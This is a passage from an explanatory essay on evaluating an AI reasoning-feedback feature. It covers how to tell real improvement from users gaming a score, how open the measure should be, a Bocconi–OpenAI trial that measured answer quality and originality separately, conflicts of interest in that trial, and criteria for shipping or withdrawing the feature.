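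American schools offer a parallel. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2009) compared results on high-stakes state tests with results on the low-stakes National Assessment of Educational Progress. In several states with quite different testing systems, scores improved considerably more on the state tests.

Before concluding that users gamed the score, the company should rule out other explanations:

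- The held-out test may be too crude. If its correlation with reasoning quality were only 0.1, even an improvement of a full standard deviation would raise it by just 0.1, which this trial couldn't distinguish from 0.05. The company can check whether people with training in argument do better on it than people without.
- People may have learned something that doesn't transfer. Blind raters can compare the groups' everyday arguments. If they see an improvement there, users reason better about familiar matters. If they see none, gaming is more likely.
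- The score group may have made less effort once there was no score to earn. A small payment for careful work, offered to everyone, would help to show this. It would still count against the score, since it would mean that people had lost interest in reasoning without it.
- Low scorers may have turned the feature off. If the bottom 30% disappear from the figures, the average of the rest is 0.5 standard deviations higher, although nobody has improved. The company can prevent this by continuing to calculate scores for everyone.
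- The rating model may have changed during the trial. Rescoring all the arguments with one version would remove the problem.

### Signs of gaming in the logs

The logs can show how people raised their scores, and one clue is which parts of the score rose. IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, describes a project that looked for unusually large gains on the predictable parts of a test. In a reasoning product, the equivalent would be a large rise in points for mentioning a counterargument but almost no rise in points for judging the strength of evidence.

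| Sign | Harmless explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More arguments contain stock phrases, such as "I recognise that others disagree" | Users picked up the wording from the assistant | Delete the phrases from a sample and rescore it. If scores fall, stop rewarding them |
| Gaps between messages get shorter | Users know the subject or read the evidence elsewhere | Stop giving credit for the number of replies, and ask about a specific detail of the evidence |
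| Users bring easier topics | Few difficult questions came up that month | Compare people only on set topics, and remove the score from everyday chats |

Every sign should also be measured in the no-feedback group over the same weeks. If users in both groups bring easier topics in August, the score isn't the cause.

Reading speed gives a rough check on the gaps. Contractor and Reyes assume that students read about 250 words a minute, so an article of 1,250 words takes about five minutes. If many people in the score group reply after 20 seconds to say they have considered it, they are probably collecting points. The company shouldn't make them wait five minutes before replying, because they could simply leave the article open. It also shouldn't accuse anyone of cheating, because the logs are better evidence about the feature than about any one person, and a quick reader and someone gaming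 the score can produce the same logs.

### Changing the measure or keeping it secret

A company could replace a score once people have learned to game it. The old tricks stop working, but users soon look for new ones. The company also can't compare new scores with old ones unless it rates the same arguments with both methods. People who had improved honestly by the old standard may see their scores fall without knowing why.

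*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports three trials that changed only part of high-stakes mathematics tests, mixing in audit items to reveal inflated scores on the rest of the test. The researchers chose tests in which earlier work had documented score inflation, and the audit items often worked as expected. A product that gives feedback on reasoning could similarly ask users an occasional unscored question in an unfamiliar form, such as what evidence would most weaken their conclusion.

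Keeping the whole measure secret makes it harder to game, but it also prevents a user from disputing her score. She may suspect that the company is grading her opinions, and the company can't easily reassure her without revealing how the score works. If she discovers that the company has been secretly rating her, she has good reason to distrust its other feedback too. The secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView angered the forum's moderators even though its purpose was academic.

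A trial needs much less secrecy. The company can tell volunteers that it will test their reasoning, what it will record and who will read it. It can withhold only the test topics and the detailed marking guide until the trial ends. It should also tell volunteers from the start that the feedback will stop for a while. After the trial, the company can publish the guide and write new topics for the next one. No decision about a particular user should depend on a measure that user can't inspect.

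### Measuring quality and originality separately

A held-out measure may be too narrow even if nobody can game it. If raters reward only sound, conventional answers, feedback that makes people's ideas more original could look useless or even harmful. A trial by Bocconi University and OpenAI shows why it helps to measure quality and originality separately.

In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13 classes, with 1,053 first-year students in total, to receive ChatGPT, training in causal reasoning, both or neither. The training was a short game with lessons, 12 questions and feedback. It taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each step should work, and say when it might fail. The other students played a version without lessons or feedback.

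Everyone then wrote about 180 words advising the university on how to get more former students to notice and buy its merchandise. Twenty master's students, who didn't know which group each answer came from, rated the answers from 1 to 5 on those two marketing goals, with three raters per answer. Separately, the researchers used AI models to extract the ideas from each answer and measured how far they were from other students' ideas. The results below are differences from students who had neither ChatGPT nor training:

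| | Marketing score | Number of ideas | Distance from other students' ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +0.86 | +2.3 | No clear change |
| Training | −0.11 | +0.3 | +0.5 standard deviations |
| Both | +0.83 | +3.3 | +0.5 standard deviations |

Trained students explained more often why their ideas should work (by about 0.55 standard deviations) and when they might not (0.85). Answers with these features tended to get lower marketing scores, as did answers further from the usual ones. If the trial had measured only the marketing score, the training would have seemed slightly harmful. ChatGPT would have seemed almost useless in a trial that measured only originality. An answer's distance from the usual ones doesn't measure its merit, since a bad idea can also be unusual.

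The trial is a better model for choosing outcomes than for testing whether improvement lasts. Students with ChatGPT could use it while writing, so their scores measure what they produced with its help. Asirvatham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether students learned anything they would retain. The training group wrote immediately after the game and was reminded in the instructions to use what it had taught.

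The sample of 1,053 students is also less informative than it looks, because students in the same class share a teacher and a timetable. Classes averaged about 81 students, so if just 5% of the variation in scores lay between classes, the trial would be about as informative as one that assigned 211 students individually. The power calculation in the public registration, *Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Asirvatham, 2025), appears not to account for this. It gives 80% power to detect a difference of 0.2 with 800 students. ChatGPT's effect on the marketing score is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance, but the small loss from training is much less certain.

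OpenAI has an interest in the result. Two of the researchers work there, and two others worked on the study, one as an employee and one as a contractor. MediaLaws' *Training the Mind in the Age of Machines* reports that Bocconi signed a two-year agreement with the company to give students and staff ChatGPT from June 2025. Preregistering the trial and using blind raters reduce the risk of bias, but they don't control how people describe the findings. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) states that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT", but the paper says its design did not trace how students thought. In the version published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research, Asirvatham and colleagues write that neither treatment harmed any outcome, but the August paper reports the small fall in marketing scores after training.

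A company that tests its own feedback has the same conflict of interest. It should publish its outcome measures and decision rules before the trial begins, have outsiders rate the arguments, and commit to releasing the results even if they are disappointing.

### When to ship, change or withdraw the feature

The company should ship the feedback if people who receive it reason better on unfamiliar topics, keep at least part of that gain after the feedback stops, and remain as willing to examine evidence as people who never had it. It might set 0.1 standard deviations as the smallest gain worth having. Finding no significant loss of motivation isn't enough to show that the feedback does no harm, because a test with 393 people per group could easily miss a loss of 0.1 standard deviations. The company should check that the margin of error excludes any loss it would consider serious.

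If comments and a score work equally well, the company should ship the comments, which are harder to game. If people improve only while the feedback is on, the company can offer it as a reminder or reduce it gradually to see whether the habit lasts. If everyday arguments improve but those on new topics don't, the comments may be too specific, and practice on more varied questions might help. If displayed scores rise far more than held-out results, the company should remove the score before trying to fix it. An inconclusive result justifies running a larger trial, and perhaps keeping descriptive comments as an option meanwhile, but not launching a score.

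The company should withdraw any version of the feedback that makes people reason worse, or leaves them less willing to think a question through once the feedback is gone. An average can hide these harms, so the company should also look at the results for people who started with the weakest arguments. Liu, Sweet and colleagues estimated that their AI tutor lowered grades more for students who were the first in their families to attend university. If a similar harm appears during a trial, the company should stop giving the feedback to the people it is harming.

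After launch, a new version of the model can change both the comments and how people respond to them, so the company should keep a small random group of consenting users without the feature and repeat the held-out test after each major update.
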